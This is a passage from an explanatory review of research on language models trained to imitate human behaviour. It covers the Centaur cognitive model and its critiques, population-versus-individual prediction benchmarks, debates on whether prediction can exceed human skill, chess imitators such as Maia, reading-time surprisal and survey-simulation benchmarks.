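In most of those fine-tuning experiments, language models wrote the training examples. Centaur is a purer case of imitation, because volunteers in psychology experiments made all the choices it learned to predict. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on Psych-101, a collection of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments.

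The researchers wrote out each person's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw, each choice and its result. They computed the log loss only on the choices, so the model learned to predict what people did rather than how the experiments were worded. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA, training add-on matrices equal to 0.15 per cent of the model's size. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor.

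### New people, new stories and new tasks

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They then tested it on experiments that differed more from the training data. One kept the structure of a training task but replaced its story about spaceships searching planets for treasure with one about magic carpets. Another, called Maggie's farm, gave people three options with unknown rewards, whereas the most similar training experiment had two. They also used logic questions based on the American law school entrance test, although the training data, Psych-101, contains no experiments on logical reasoning.

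| Average log loss | Centaur | Llama | Standard psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

A loss of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave a 64 per cent probability to the person's choice, compared with 56 per cent for Llama. Fine-tuning lowered the loss by 0.14 for new people and by 0.12, 0.20 and 0.27 in the new experiments, so its benefit didn't fade as the experiments became less familiar.

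The table shows that Centaur matched people more closely than the alternatives did, but it doesn't show how close the match was because it omits the lowest possible loss for each experiment. Some of the changes to the experiments were also small. For example, Psych-101 includes tasks with two options and tasks with more than three, so a three-option task falls between tasks the model had already learned. Centaur's developers also tested it on six further experiments. In five of them, including moral dilemmas and economic games, it predicted people clearly better than Llama did. In the sixth, which required long sequences of decisions, the difference could have been due to chance.

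In 2026, Binz and colleagues tested Centaur again, using tasks it had not trained on from the larger collection they had used to study post-training. Fine-tuning on human choices had improved its predictions by 0.28 standard deviations on average, about twice the size of the harm they found from training models to reason.

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) got less encouraging results with fourteen smaller models they trained on Psych-101. On new participants in familiar experiments, all fourteen predicted people better than the best model without this training. On 18 new experiments, only three did, partly because the best model without this training was also one of the largest. Each doubling of the number of participants from the same 160 experiments helped less than the one before. Oh and Gobet suspect that a wider range of experiments would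 help more, but they didn't test this.

### Predicting one choice and playing the whole game

All of these results come from step-by-step prediction, in which the model sees the person's actual previous choices before it predicts the next one. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) use a very simple program to explain how a model can score well on such a test and still behave unlike a person. The program ignores everything except the previous choice, which it repeats with a fixed probability.

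Suppose a person chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The first machine pays out 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, until they swap after turn 50. The person notices after turn 53 and plays the second machine from then on. If the program repeats the previous choice with a probability of 0.99, it gives that probability to 98 of the 99 choices after the first, and 0.01 to the switch. Its average log loss is

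(98 × 0.010 + 4.605) / 99 ≈ 0.06

Tossing a coin would score 0.69, so the program looks like an excellent model of this person. But when it plays alone, it has about a 10 per cent chance of changing machines in the ten turns after the swap, the same as in any other ten turns. In the step-by-step test, the program receives the person's actual choices, so it registers the switch one turn late. In a free-running simulation, it has no such record to follow. Unlike the compounding error described earlier, this failure doesn't require an earlier mistake, because the program never had any information about why people switch.

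Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur both ways on a task like this. The choices it had to predict came from a simulated learner, not from people. After each turn, the learner updates its estimate *V* of the machine it played:

*V* ← *V* + 0.5 (*r* − *V*)

where *r* is 1 for a payout and 0 for none. The bigger the gap between its two estimates, the more often it plays the better machine. With estimates of 0.8 and 0.2, it picks the better one about 82 per cent of the time. Two turns without a payout reduce the 0.8 to 0.2, and it then picks either machine with equal probability. So it starts to switch soon after a swap, as people and animals do.

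Centaur predicted the learner's choices better than Llama did, but when it played alone, it moved only weakly towards the better machine after the swap. In some runs it never moved, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Llama behaved more like the learner when it played alone. The learner was a program, so this part of the study compares Centaur with a theory of learning rather than with people. Still, it would also be odd for a person never to leave a machine after it stopped paying.

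In the horizon task, participants make four choices as instructed, then either one free choice or six. With six choices left, people more often try an option that seems worse so far, because they can still use what they learn from it. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a standard learning model did. But when it made its own choices, it didn't reproduce this effect, and its choices didn't improve over the six turns as much as people's did. Centaur's training data, Psych-101, includes this task, so unfamiliarity with the task doesn't explain the failure.

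Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play the horizon task alone, with better results. It earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and favoured uncertain options about as strongly as people did. Two players can earn the same average reward with different patterns of choices, so the match in reward is compatible with what Namazova and colleagues found, but the two findings about exploration are harder to reconcile.

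Centaur also did well in other free-running tests by Binz and colleagues. In the spaceship task, its simulated players showed the same mixture of learning strategies as real ones. In another test, which used economic games, it correctly predicted the actions of human players 64 per cent of the time and those of an artificial player only 35 per cent of the time. Human participants had also found the artificial player harder to predict.

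Centaur was tested on a card-sorting task that was new to it. The player has to work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and adapt when the rule changes without warning. When Centaur played alone, it made many more mistakes than students did. It kept using rules after feedback that they were wrong, and dropped rules after feedback that they were right. A psychological model with four adjustable numbers was better than Centaur at both predicting the students' next choices and playing like them.

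Namazova and colleagues had fitted the four-number model to data from other students who took the same test, but in Binz and colleagues' tests on new tasks, the psychological models had been fitted to a different experiment. This suggests that Centaur is most useful when nobody has data on a task yet, and that a simple model can predict people better once some data exist.

### Removing or contradicting the instructions

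Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur's predictions depend on the task instructions. They took the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best and either deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the person's key presses, or replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J".

Centaur still predicted people better than standard psychological models on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted or replaced, and on two of the four when only the key presses were left. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical patterns. But every alteration made its predictions worse, so it makes some use of the deleted text. Centaur's developers hadn't answered questions about the study when Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human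 thinking?*

The instruction to answer "J" is a weaker test than it seems, because the text still contained the person's real choices. Someone who has just pressed another key several times is not following the instruction, and a good predictor should expect that to continue. A free-running simulation would be a better test, because real people would mostly press J if told to, and the model would have no contrary choices to copy.

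The result with bare key presses is harder to explain away, and it suggests that some of Centaur's success comes from picking up on people's habits, such as repeating or alternating their choices. Similarly, in two experiments, Centaur did no better than the standard psychological models when its developers showed it each question without the person's earlier answers.

Oh and Gobet tested this explanation on 27 experiments, using eight of their own smaller models. They first deleted the instructions, then also replaced the details of what people saw and what happened next with vague phrases such as "some points", and finally removed almost everything except the choices. They scored each version on a scale where 1 means the model predicts as well as it does with the full text and 0 means it does no better than guessing.

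| Text given to the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Details also replaced by vague phrases | −0.12 |
| Little except the choices | −0.26 |

For a choice between two options with a normal loss of 0.44, a score of 0.84 corresponds to a loss of 0.48. A score of −0.12 corresponds to a loss of 0.72, which is worse than random guessing. So these models depend heavily on what people saw and what happened to them, and much less on the instructions. Past choices may still contain useful information, because the vague phrases were probably unfamiliar to the models, which may explain the worse-than-random score.

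The models also used the order of events when it mattered. Shuffling the earlier trials hardly changed the predictions when people compared unrelated sets of three objects, but changed them a lot when each financial offer depended on the person's previous answer. This difference is hard to explain if the models only continue a pattern of key presses.

### Human limits that the model doesn't share

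Bowers, a professor at the University of Bristol, and colleagues tested Centaur for abilities that no person has. It recalled up to 256 digits, while most people manage about seven, and it gave reaction times of 1 millisecond. In their critique, *Centaur*, they call the model's behaviour under simple changes and absurd instructions "wildly implausible". They argue that Binz and colleagues never tested the model severely enough to find such failures.

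The digits are still in Centaur's input when it answers, so it only has to copy them, whereas a person has to remember them. Researchers have little reason to give 256 digits to people who can remember seven, so the training data probably contained no examples of people failing at that length. To match people, the model would have had to infer their limit from shorter lists, but it kept Llama's ability to copy.

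Binz and colleagues had reported good results on reaction times, but they estimated those times from how evenly Centaur spread its probability over the options, because people take longer over choices that are less clear-cut. These estimates fitted nearly four million human response times better than estimates from Llama or the psychological models did. A model's probabilities can therefore contain useful information about human timing even if the times it writes down are absurd.

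Bowers and colleagues also object that predicting people isn't the same as explaining them. Binz accepts much of this. He told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur doesn't yet lead to a new theory of the mind, and that he hopes it can be a benchmark for new theories. For predicting behaviour in new situations, the objection matters mainly because a model that reaches the same answers as people by a different method will give different answers when its method works and theirs fails, as with the 256 digits.

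### Matching the crowd but not the person

In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared 20 models on twelve tasks, most of them based on economic games and personality questionnaires. Centaur ranked second at reproducing the distribution of answers in a population, but eighteenth at predicting individuals. The standard deviation of its answers was 0.93 times that of human answers, compared with 0.53 to 0.70 times for the leading general-purpose models. When the models had to predict a person's questionnaire answer from facts such as their age and gender, Centaur was right 24.7 per cent of the time, and the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, 32.4 per cent.

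Arithmetic explains part of the contrast. In the amber-light example, a model that picks actions at random in the same proportions as the drivers reproduces the spread perfectly, but it predicts an individual driver's action correctly only 46 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). A model that always answers "brake" is right 60 per cent of the time but has no spread. Huang and colleagues used the same predictions for both rankings, so a model that imitates the variety in people's behaviour loses accuracy on individuals unless it has enough information about each of them.

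Better training data can improve both results. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two general-purpose models on 649,394 examples, mostly of the same kinds of task. This improved the match to populations by 46 to 63 per cent and the match to individuals by 4 to 12 per cent. No existing model was close to perfect even for populations. On average, the best result on each task was 4.6 times as far from the human distribution as a fresh sample of human answers would be.

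### Theories found on simulated people

A model with these faults can still be useful for research. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) used Centaur to look for theories of how people choose between two products when they have up to five ratings of each, some more reliable than others. The team includes three of Centaur's developers and one of the researchers who wrote *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. They accept that Centaur sometimes behaves differently from people.

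They gave most of the work to AI agents, which repeated the following cycle 25 times:

1. Design experiments for which two competing theories make different predictions.
2. Have Centaur play 25 participants in each experiment.
3. Compare its choices with what each theory predicts.
4. Rewrite the theory that did worse, or replace it with a new one.

The researchers then tested the two final theories on ten experiments with real people. In one theory, people look at the most reliable ratings first and stop if one product is far enough ahead on one of them. Otherwise, they weigh all the ratings. This theory's predictions of the share of people who would choose each product were typically off by 14 percentage points, and the other theory's by 18. Two well-known rules of thumb, which the agents had started from, were off by 33 and 40 points. When the researchers ran the same procedure on people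 instead of Centaur, the resulting theories were off by about 13 points, but they had an advantage because the agents had developed them on these same ten experiments.

So theories developed entirely on simulated choices were nearly as accurate as theories developed on human ones. Jagadish and colleagues explain that Centaur only had to be right about the differences that separate one theory from another, and didn't have to reproduce human behaviour exactly. The task was also easy for Centaur, because Psych-101 contains a simpler version with yes-or-no ratings. Participants received no feedback and each choice was independent of the last, so the problems with learning over many turns couldn't arise. The researchers recommend moving to human participants when experiments differ more from Centaur's training data or when the competing theories make similar predictions.

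Some of this success may be due to the agents. They ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose training text presumably includes a lot of psychology, and they considered only plausible theories. Repeating the search with a deliberately worse simulator would show how much Centaur contributed.

### New rules and different games

*Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models simulate people when the rules or incentives change. The researchers used prompts instead of fine-tuning, so the results are evidence about describing people to a model more than about imitation training. One language model read records of people playing a game and wrote a profile of each player. Another model then played the game under different rules, with these profiles in its prompt. The researchers compared the outcomes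 with those of new people who played under the same new rules.

They did this with three kinds of game. In public-goods games, players decide how much to pay into a shared pot that benefits everyone. In bargaining games, three players trade chips that are worth different amounts to each of them. In money-request games, each player asks for a sum and can earn a bonus that depends on what the other player asks for. In the table, 0 is the score of an uninformed guess, and 100 means the simulation matches people as well as another group of people would.

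| Game | No profile | Best single trait from the same kind of game |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | −1.0 | 65.5 |
| Bargaining | 40.5 | 77.5 |
| Money requests | 12.2 | 73.5 |

In the public-goods games, the best single trait was how sharply a player cuts their contributions after others behave badly. Full profiles of up to 30 traits did no better than a single well-chosen trait. The traits that helped most under the old rules also tended to help most under the new ones. General descriptions of people from other sources helped less, and the best of them scored 18.6 in the public-goods games.

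Some profiles transferred between games better than others. Traits from public-goods and bargaining games improved the simulation of money requests. But when Na and colleagues used the money-request trait in public-goods games, the score fell to −68.0, far worse than with no profile. They suggest that a single request provides too little information about a person to be useful in other games, while a long game or negotiation provides more.

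Na and colleagues calculated the good score for money requests by pooling requests made under many related payoff rules, but when they compared simulated and human requests under each rule separately, the model did better without a profile. The profiles helped it reproduce how often people ask for large or small sums overall, but not how people respond to a particular change in the rules. Someone who wants to test a new incentive before trying it on people would need to predict that response.

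### Which changes break the match

Changing only the wording of a task seems to affect how well models match people the least. Instructions that demand different behaviour can affect it more, since Bowers and colleagues report that Centaur behaved very implausibly when given absurd ones. When incentives change within a familiar game, a simulation can still reproduce the overall pattern of behaviour, but the evidence from money requests suggests that it may mispredict the effect of a particular change.

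Whether the training data covered a new task's subject is a poor guide to whether the model will match people on it. Centaur improved on Llama in logic, which its fine-tuning data didn't cover, but did badly at card sorting, even though that requires learning from feedback, as many of its training experiments do. The match is most likely to fail where people's behaviour depends on a limit that the model doesn't have, such as a short memory. Oh and Gobet add that nobody has tested whether models like these still match people when outcomes are more extreme than any in Psych-101.

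Letting the model act alone for many turns is the most serious change, because the model can then stop behaving like people even in experiments that were part of its training data. The same model can still predict people well in an unfamiliar experiment if it sees their earlier choices. Anyone who wants to use such a model in place of people should run it alone and check the pattern of its choices over time, as well as its average score.

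## Does a more capable model imitate people more closely or less?

A more capable model imitates people more closely if "more capable" means having a lower log loss. Training can lower the loss only by reducing the model's divergence from people, so a model that predicts human text better is closer, on average over the training distribution, to the people who wrote it. But most people would call a model capable because it plays strong chess, passes hard exams or proves theorems. People make mistakes at all of these, so a model could get better at them by imitating people either more or less closely.

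### Does prediction have a human ceiling?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a model trained to predict human text can become more intelligent than the people who wrote it, because a text can be much harder to predict than to write. *What Broke & Why* presents the opposing view that an imitator can at best become as good as its demonstrator.

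Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Whoever made the list only had to multiply. A model reading left to right sees the product first, so to predict the primes it has to factor the product, which is far harder. Similarly, scientists write the results section of a paper after running the experiment, while a model has to predict the results from the text before them. People may also spend hours on a paragraph that the model must predict with a fixed amount of computation per word.

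Yudkowsky argues that making a mistake takes no skill, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make requires knowing that person well. He compares the model to an actress who plays a character by correctly guessing the character's errors, without being prone to them herself. He concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if a model solved it by thinking as humans do.

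*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, an online supplement to a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, adds the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the position of Mars night after night but never found the laws of its motion. A model trained to predict his next entry would do better if it worked out those laws, even if none of its training text contained them.

The planetary experiment by Vafa and colleagues, described earlier, partly tests this. Their model learned to predict orbits without developing a bias towards Newton's law. According to the supplement, models trained on orbits fail to apply Newtonian mechanics, but nothing rules out their doing so in principle.

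### The replies

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed in the comments that a model could in the limit become much smarter than a human by learning to predict. But he doubted that you can tell much about a model that does a task imperfectly from how hard the task is to do perfectly. For example, a program might play rock paper scissors after seeing its opponent's move in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, so in a sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem, but a program can win a third of its games by choosing moves at random.

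The list of primes shows how weak the pressure to learn a hard skill can be. There are about 400 million ten-digit primes, so a model that can only guess the first factor has a loss of about 20 nats on it. If the training data contain one such entry per billion tokens, learning to factor would lower the average loss by 0.00000002 nats per token, which is less than a tiny improvement in predicting commas would.

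Christiano also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what people say, or *by* predicting what they say. One could ask a model directly how a news story will turn out, or ask it to continue the text of a person reasoning about the outcome step by step. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning, which works for the model for the same reason it works for people. Christiano expected AI to transform the world long before models predicted so well that human reasoning steps no longer helped them.

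Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, objected to the comparison of difficulty. Human brains also predict their sensory input, and that task has no upper limit on its difficulty either. He argued that people and models differ in the data they predict and the limits on their computation. When computation is limited, reproducing the process that causes someone's systematic mistakes is often the most efficient way to predict them. A model would gain little by trying to predict random mistakes, which are like lottery numbers.

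A commenter called titotal argued that a future GPT that learned chess only from human games would learn how people play, and that the chess program Stockfish would easily beat it. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give the outcome before the events. If game records named the winner first, a user could ask a sufficiently good predictor to continue a game that White wins, and might get superhuman play. But titotal thought this would still be pattern matching on human games.

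### Superhuman skill and unhuman output

Yudkowsky's examples support the claim that predicting text allows superhuman skill. They give much less support to the claim that a model with such skill would stop producing human-looking output. A perfect predictor of a weak chess player would play exactly like that player, mistakes included. Another commenter, Ward A, remarked that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was already better than people at predicting most text. GPT-2 still wrote worse than people do.

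The list of primes is an exception. Given only the product, a perfect predictor would write the same two primes that appear on the web page, but a person could hardly have factored the product by hand. Whoever wrote the list already knew the primes, just as the robot demonstrators remembered information the controllers didn't have. So a model can reproduce human text perfectly and still do things that no person could do from the same information. This can happen wherever people write things in a different order from how they worked them out.

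The program that runs the model can also make its output less human, because the program doesn't have to select actions in proportion to the probabilities the model computes.

### How a copy can beat its teachers

Suppose 40 per cent of players find the right move in some chess position, and the rest split equally among four wrong ones. A model that imitates them perfectly gives the right move a probability of 0.40 and each wrong move 0.15. If the model picks moves at random in these proportions, it plays the right move 40 per cent of the time, as people do, but if it always picks the most probable move, it plays the right one every time.

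Programs usually have a setting, called the temperature, that selects a point between these extremes. At temperature *T*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

| Temperature | Right move | Each wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain sampling) | 40% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 9% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 2% |
| Near 0 (always the top choice) | 100% | 0% |

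This works only because the players make different mistakes. If 45 per cent of players fell for the same trap and 40 per cent found the right move, a program that always played the most common move would fall for the trap every time.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that, in a simple setting, a model can beat the best expert it learned from only if the temperature is lowered. They assumed that every expert is equally likely to supply the answer to any input. A model that fits the data perfectly then gives the average of the experts' probabilities, so with plain sampling its expected score is the average of their scores, which can't exceed the best expert's. But if the model's top choices score higher than the best expert does, the model also beats that expert at any sufficiently low temperature. This can happen even with a single expert, provided the expert's mistakes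 are random, so the limit stated in *What Broke & Why* holds for plain sampling but not in general.

Researchers trained three small transformers on games from the chess website Lichess. One learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300 and the third from players up to 1500. In 2020 the average rating on Lichess was 1525, and only 5 per cent of players were below 1000. The models saw each game as a string of characters, with no picture of the board and no statement of the rules. At a temperature of 0.001, which makes a model almost always choose the most likely next character, the first two models played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data.

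The third model didn't surpass the players it was trained on. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues think this is because better players' choices vary less, and they did find less variety in the common positions of the 1500 data. A player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but this isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. They also point out that removing mistakes doesn't show that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

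For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23 to 30 per cent. Most of the benefit came from a few positions where plain sampling risked a serious blunder. So the model became stronger by making fewer serious blunders, which are one of the most recognisable features of weak human play.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added two more ways for a model to surpass its sources. They trained language models on descriptions of a made-up world by simulated experts, who each got many facts wrong. When 100 experts each had 20 per cent of the facts right but made different mistakes, over 80 per cent of the model's top answers were correct. This was the same effect as in chess, and it disappeared with plain sampling.

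A model can also be more accurate overall than any of the experts it imitates if they write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90 per cent of the time on their own subject and 10 per cent on the other's, and each writes 90 per cent of their text on their own subject. Each averages 50 per cent over both subjects, but a perfect imitator with plain sampling is right 82 per cent of the time on either (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The theorem in *Transcendence* doesn't apply, because the two don't write equally often about each subject. A real person would give each of the model's answers, but no single person would give them all, so the model resembles the population much more closely than it resembles any individual.

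Finally, a model can combine facts even when no single expert knows all of them. Abreu and colleagues asked questions that required one fact from each of two experts. A small Llama model answered 34 per cent correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a simple shortcut. When the model wrote out the intermediate fact, it answered over 60 per cent correctly. Abreu and colleagues left out the discovery of new skills, which people usually have in mind when they worry about superhuman AI.

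In *Beyond the Teacher* (2026), two language models surpassed the language models they were trained to imitate because they hadn't finished copying them. The students learned to match their teachers' probabilities on simulated household chores. At their best, both solved 57 per cent of the tasks that their teachers usually failed, while the teachers solved 16 and 5 per cent of them. In one task, a student quickly learned to go to the microwave. By then, its probability for the correct next action, "heat apple", had fallen from 0.82 to 0.58 but was still far above the teacher's 0.08, so copying the teacher more closely would have made the student fail more often.

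### Playing like a person

Maia is a chess program designed to make human mistakes. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes nine versions, each trained on 12 million games between players of similar strength, with ratings from 1100 to 1900. The versions correctly predicted up to 53 per cent of people's moves, and each did best on players rated near those it was trained on.

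Stockfish matched 33 to 41 per cent of human moves, and Leela, an engine that learns by playing against itself, matched up to 46 per cent. Strength alone didn't make the engines less human. The strongest version of Leela matched people much better than the weakest did, since people often find good moves. But a weakened engine didn't play like a weak person. One middling version of Leela matched 40 per cent of moves whether the players were rated 1100 or 1900, so it wasn't making the mistakes typical of either group. Letting Maia search through possible continuations lowered its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points.

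Even Maia plays above the level of the people it imitates. According to Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, playing the 1100 version is more like facing a committee of 1100-rated players than a single one. Maia always plays its top choice of move, so the players' individual mistakes tend to cancel out.

Later chess models give some evidence about the effect of model size. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues trained a model called Allie on 91 million human games (*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, 2024). Monroe, Eilender and colleagues then trained Maia-3 in three sizes and tested it on the same positions (*Chessformer*, 2026).

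| Model | Parameters | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Allie, without search | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Maia-3, small | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, medium | 23 million | 56.6% |
| Maia-3, large | 79 million | 57.1% |

Larger Maia-3 models predicted people's moves better, but with diminishing returns. The design of the network mattered more than its size, since the small version nearly equalled a model 70 times larger. Doubling Allie's size made little difference, and its developers suspected that they were running out of human games to train on. Nobody knows how much better the predictions could get, because players of equal strength often choose different moves in the same position.

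The share of moves a model predicts correctly is also a poor measure of whether it makes human mistakes. As in the amber light example, a program that always picks the players' most common move scores higher than one that picks each move as often as the players do, even though the second program's play is indistinguishable from theirs. A model can therefore get the best score on this test while playing better than the people it imitates.

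Zhang, Jacob and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring playing strength in 7,483 online games between 2,412 people and versions of Allie and Maia. One version of Allie searched ahead, and searched for longer in positions where it predicted that a person would stop to think. Its strength differed from its opponents' by only 49 rating points on average, a gap at which the stronger side would score about 57 per cent. Against opponents rated 2500 it played at grandmaster level, though all its training data came from people. Search therefore made this model's strength more human, although it had made Maia's predictions less human. The chess results so far support titotal's guess, since none of these imitators comes close to Stockfish.

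#### What the actress knows

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) examined whether a chess model that imitates a weak player lacks a strong player's knowledge or has it but doesn't use it. They studied Maia-2, a single network that takes the players' ratings as part of its input, and collected over a million positions in which it blundered when set to a low rating and found the best move when set to a high one.

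They first trained simple classifiers to read 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were right about 96 per cent of the time at every rating. They then retrained only the network's last layer, which turns this activity into moves. With the rating set below 1200, the network now chose the best move in 83 per cent of new positions, up from 14 per cent. Most of this improvement remained when they trained the new layer only on activity from the highest rating setting, so that much didn't depend on teaching the layer to correct weak play directly.

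This result fits Yudkowsky's actress analogy well, because the network computes much of what it needs for the better move and then predicts the blunder. But Maia-2 learned from strong players as well as weak ones, so it had to learn strong play too. The experiment shows that an imitator can have more skill than the person it is imitating, but it doesn't show that the imitator has more skill than everyone in its training data. It also didn't compare the network with weak human players, who may likewise notice a threat and still choose the wrong reply. Nor does the experiment test whether a network could contain an inner optimiser, a part that searches for actions which serve some goal.

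### Larger models are worse at predicting how people read

People read a word more slowly when they don't expect it. Psychologists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, which is a language model's log loss on that word. If a model's expectations are like a reader's, its surprisals should predict how long the reader spends on each word.

Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, compared thirteen models from two families on two collections of reading times. Within each family, each larger model predicted the text better but the reading times worse than the smaller ones did. The larger models underestimated how long people spend on names and overestimated how long they spend on words such as "may" and "and". Oh and Schuler suggest that large models memorise sequences from their training data, so they may easily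 predict a name that slows a reader down.

*Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) separated the effect of model size from that of training. Most models of ordinary size predicted reading times best after about two billion training tokens, then became less accurate with more training. The amount of data appeared to be the main cause of this pattern, although a model also needed a certain size before it could predict reading times well.

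Someone who reads for two hours a day at 250 words a minute gets through about 770 million words in 70 years. Two billion tokens is therefore about two lifetimes of reading, and the 10 trillion tokens used to train GPT-6 Astra are about 10,000. A model trained on that much text is unlikely to assign low probability to the same things that surprise one reader.

These results are consistent with the rule that lower log loss means closer imitation. The models learned to predict what people write, but researchers compared their predictions with how long people take to read. Learning an obscure name makes a model better at predicting the writer who used it, but worse at matching a reader who stumbles over it. The findings support Yudkowsky's view that good predictors needn't process text as people do, but they provide little evidence about whether a larger model's writing looks less human. Centaur's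 estimates of response times suggest that training on human choices can also improve the match to human timing.

### Larger models are better at predicting survey answers

In another kind of test, the model predicts how a group of people will divide over a question. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets covering surveys, moral dilemmas, gambles and personality tests, with participants from more than 130 countries. They scored 45 models by

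*S* = 100 × (1 − TVD(*P*, *Q*) / TVD(*P*, *U*))

where *P* is the distribution of human answers, *Q* is the model's prediction and *U* gives every answer the same probability. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the differences between two sets of probabilities. (In practice, they averaged the bottom of the fraction over each dataset.)

A perfect prediction scores 100, and one that spreads the probability evenly scores 0. The amber-light model would score about 35 after its first training step, and the version that nearly always brakes would score below −40.

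The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and most scored below 20. Within each family, the score generally rose with the logarithm of the model's size. Across eight models, the score correlated more strongly with results on a broad test of academic knowledge (0.94) than with results on competition mathematics (0.48). Giving models more time to reason didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower with reasoning than without, perhaps because deliberate reasoning is a poor guide to answers that people give quickly.

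Hu and colleagues took base models' probabilities directly, but asked the models with further training to state percentages, such as "Option A: 30%, Option B: 70%". Stating percentages worked better for those models, but it tests whether a model can describe a group of people rather than whether it would behave like one. A pollster can forecast that 30 per cent of voters will choose a party without ever voting for it. So part of the improvement with size shows that larger models know more about people, not necessarily that they behave more like them.

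Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with versions trained to follow instructions. The training helped models imitate people better, by up to 40 points, when people mostly agreed, but made them worse at it when people's answers were very divided. On questions with two answers, it helped when the split was more lopsided than roughly 76 to 24 and hurt when the split was more even. Using a statistical analysis, they attributed a gain of 6.5 points to the direct effect of the training, probably because the models followed the task better, and a loss of 1.7 points to narrower predictions.

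They attribute the narrowing to the training objectives. Log loss rewards a model for assigning probability to every answer that people give, whereas reinforcement learning with a penalty for divergence lets a model concentrate on a few high-scoring answers. Even the best models did worse than an even spread across the possible answers on some questions about manipulativeness, conspiracy beliefs and humour, possibly because their training discourages such answers.

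Later tests of post-training gave different results, but they also measured different things. Binz and colleagues found in 2026 that post-training made models slightly worse at predicting human choices, whereas in SimBench it usually helped models above 10 billion parameters. Binz and colleagues scored the probability that models gave to each person's actual response. SimBench also contains only single questions, which are more like the one-shot games in which Shapira and colleagues found that post-trained models predicted better.

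Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, haven't closed the gap, as Huang and colleagues' comparison showed.

### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis can show

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

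No mathematician had proved the Riemann Hypothesis in 167 years, so the proof by Claude and Levent Alpöge shows that a system which starts by imitating human text can go beyond what people have achieved. It doesn't show that imitation alone is enough, because developers also train models like Claude by reinforcement learning. Alpöge also guided the work, although Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

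Checking can also turn modest skill into a remarkable result without any change to the model. Suppose a proof has 50 steps, and a model gets each right one time in ten. Its chance of writing the whole proof correctly in one attempt is 10⁻⁵⁰. If a program checks each step and the model retries that step until it passes, the model needs about 500 tries in total. Real proofs don't divide up so neatly, because someone has to find the right steps to attempt. But the example shows that a superhuman result can consist of steps that each look like something a person might write.

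Chess allows a cleaner comparison of training methods. Maia uses a version of Leela's network, and each Maia learned from 12 million human games. According to McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, Leela goes from random moves to superhuman strength by playing the same number of games against itself. Leela also searches ahead when it plays, so training isn't the only difference. Still, the comparison is a reason to credit much of a system's superhuman skill to training that rewards success, where developers have used it. A later review of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* on LessWrong called the question of what a purely predictive model could do "academic in 2024", because developers were already using many other kinds of training.

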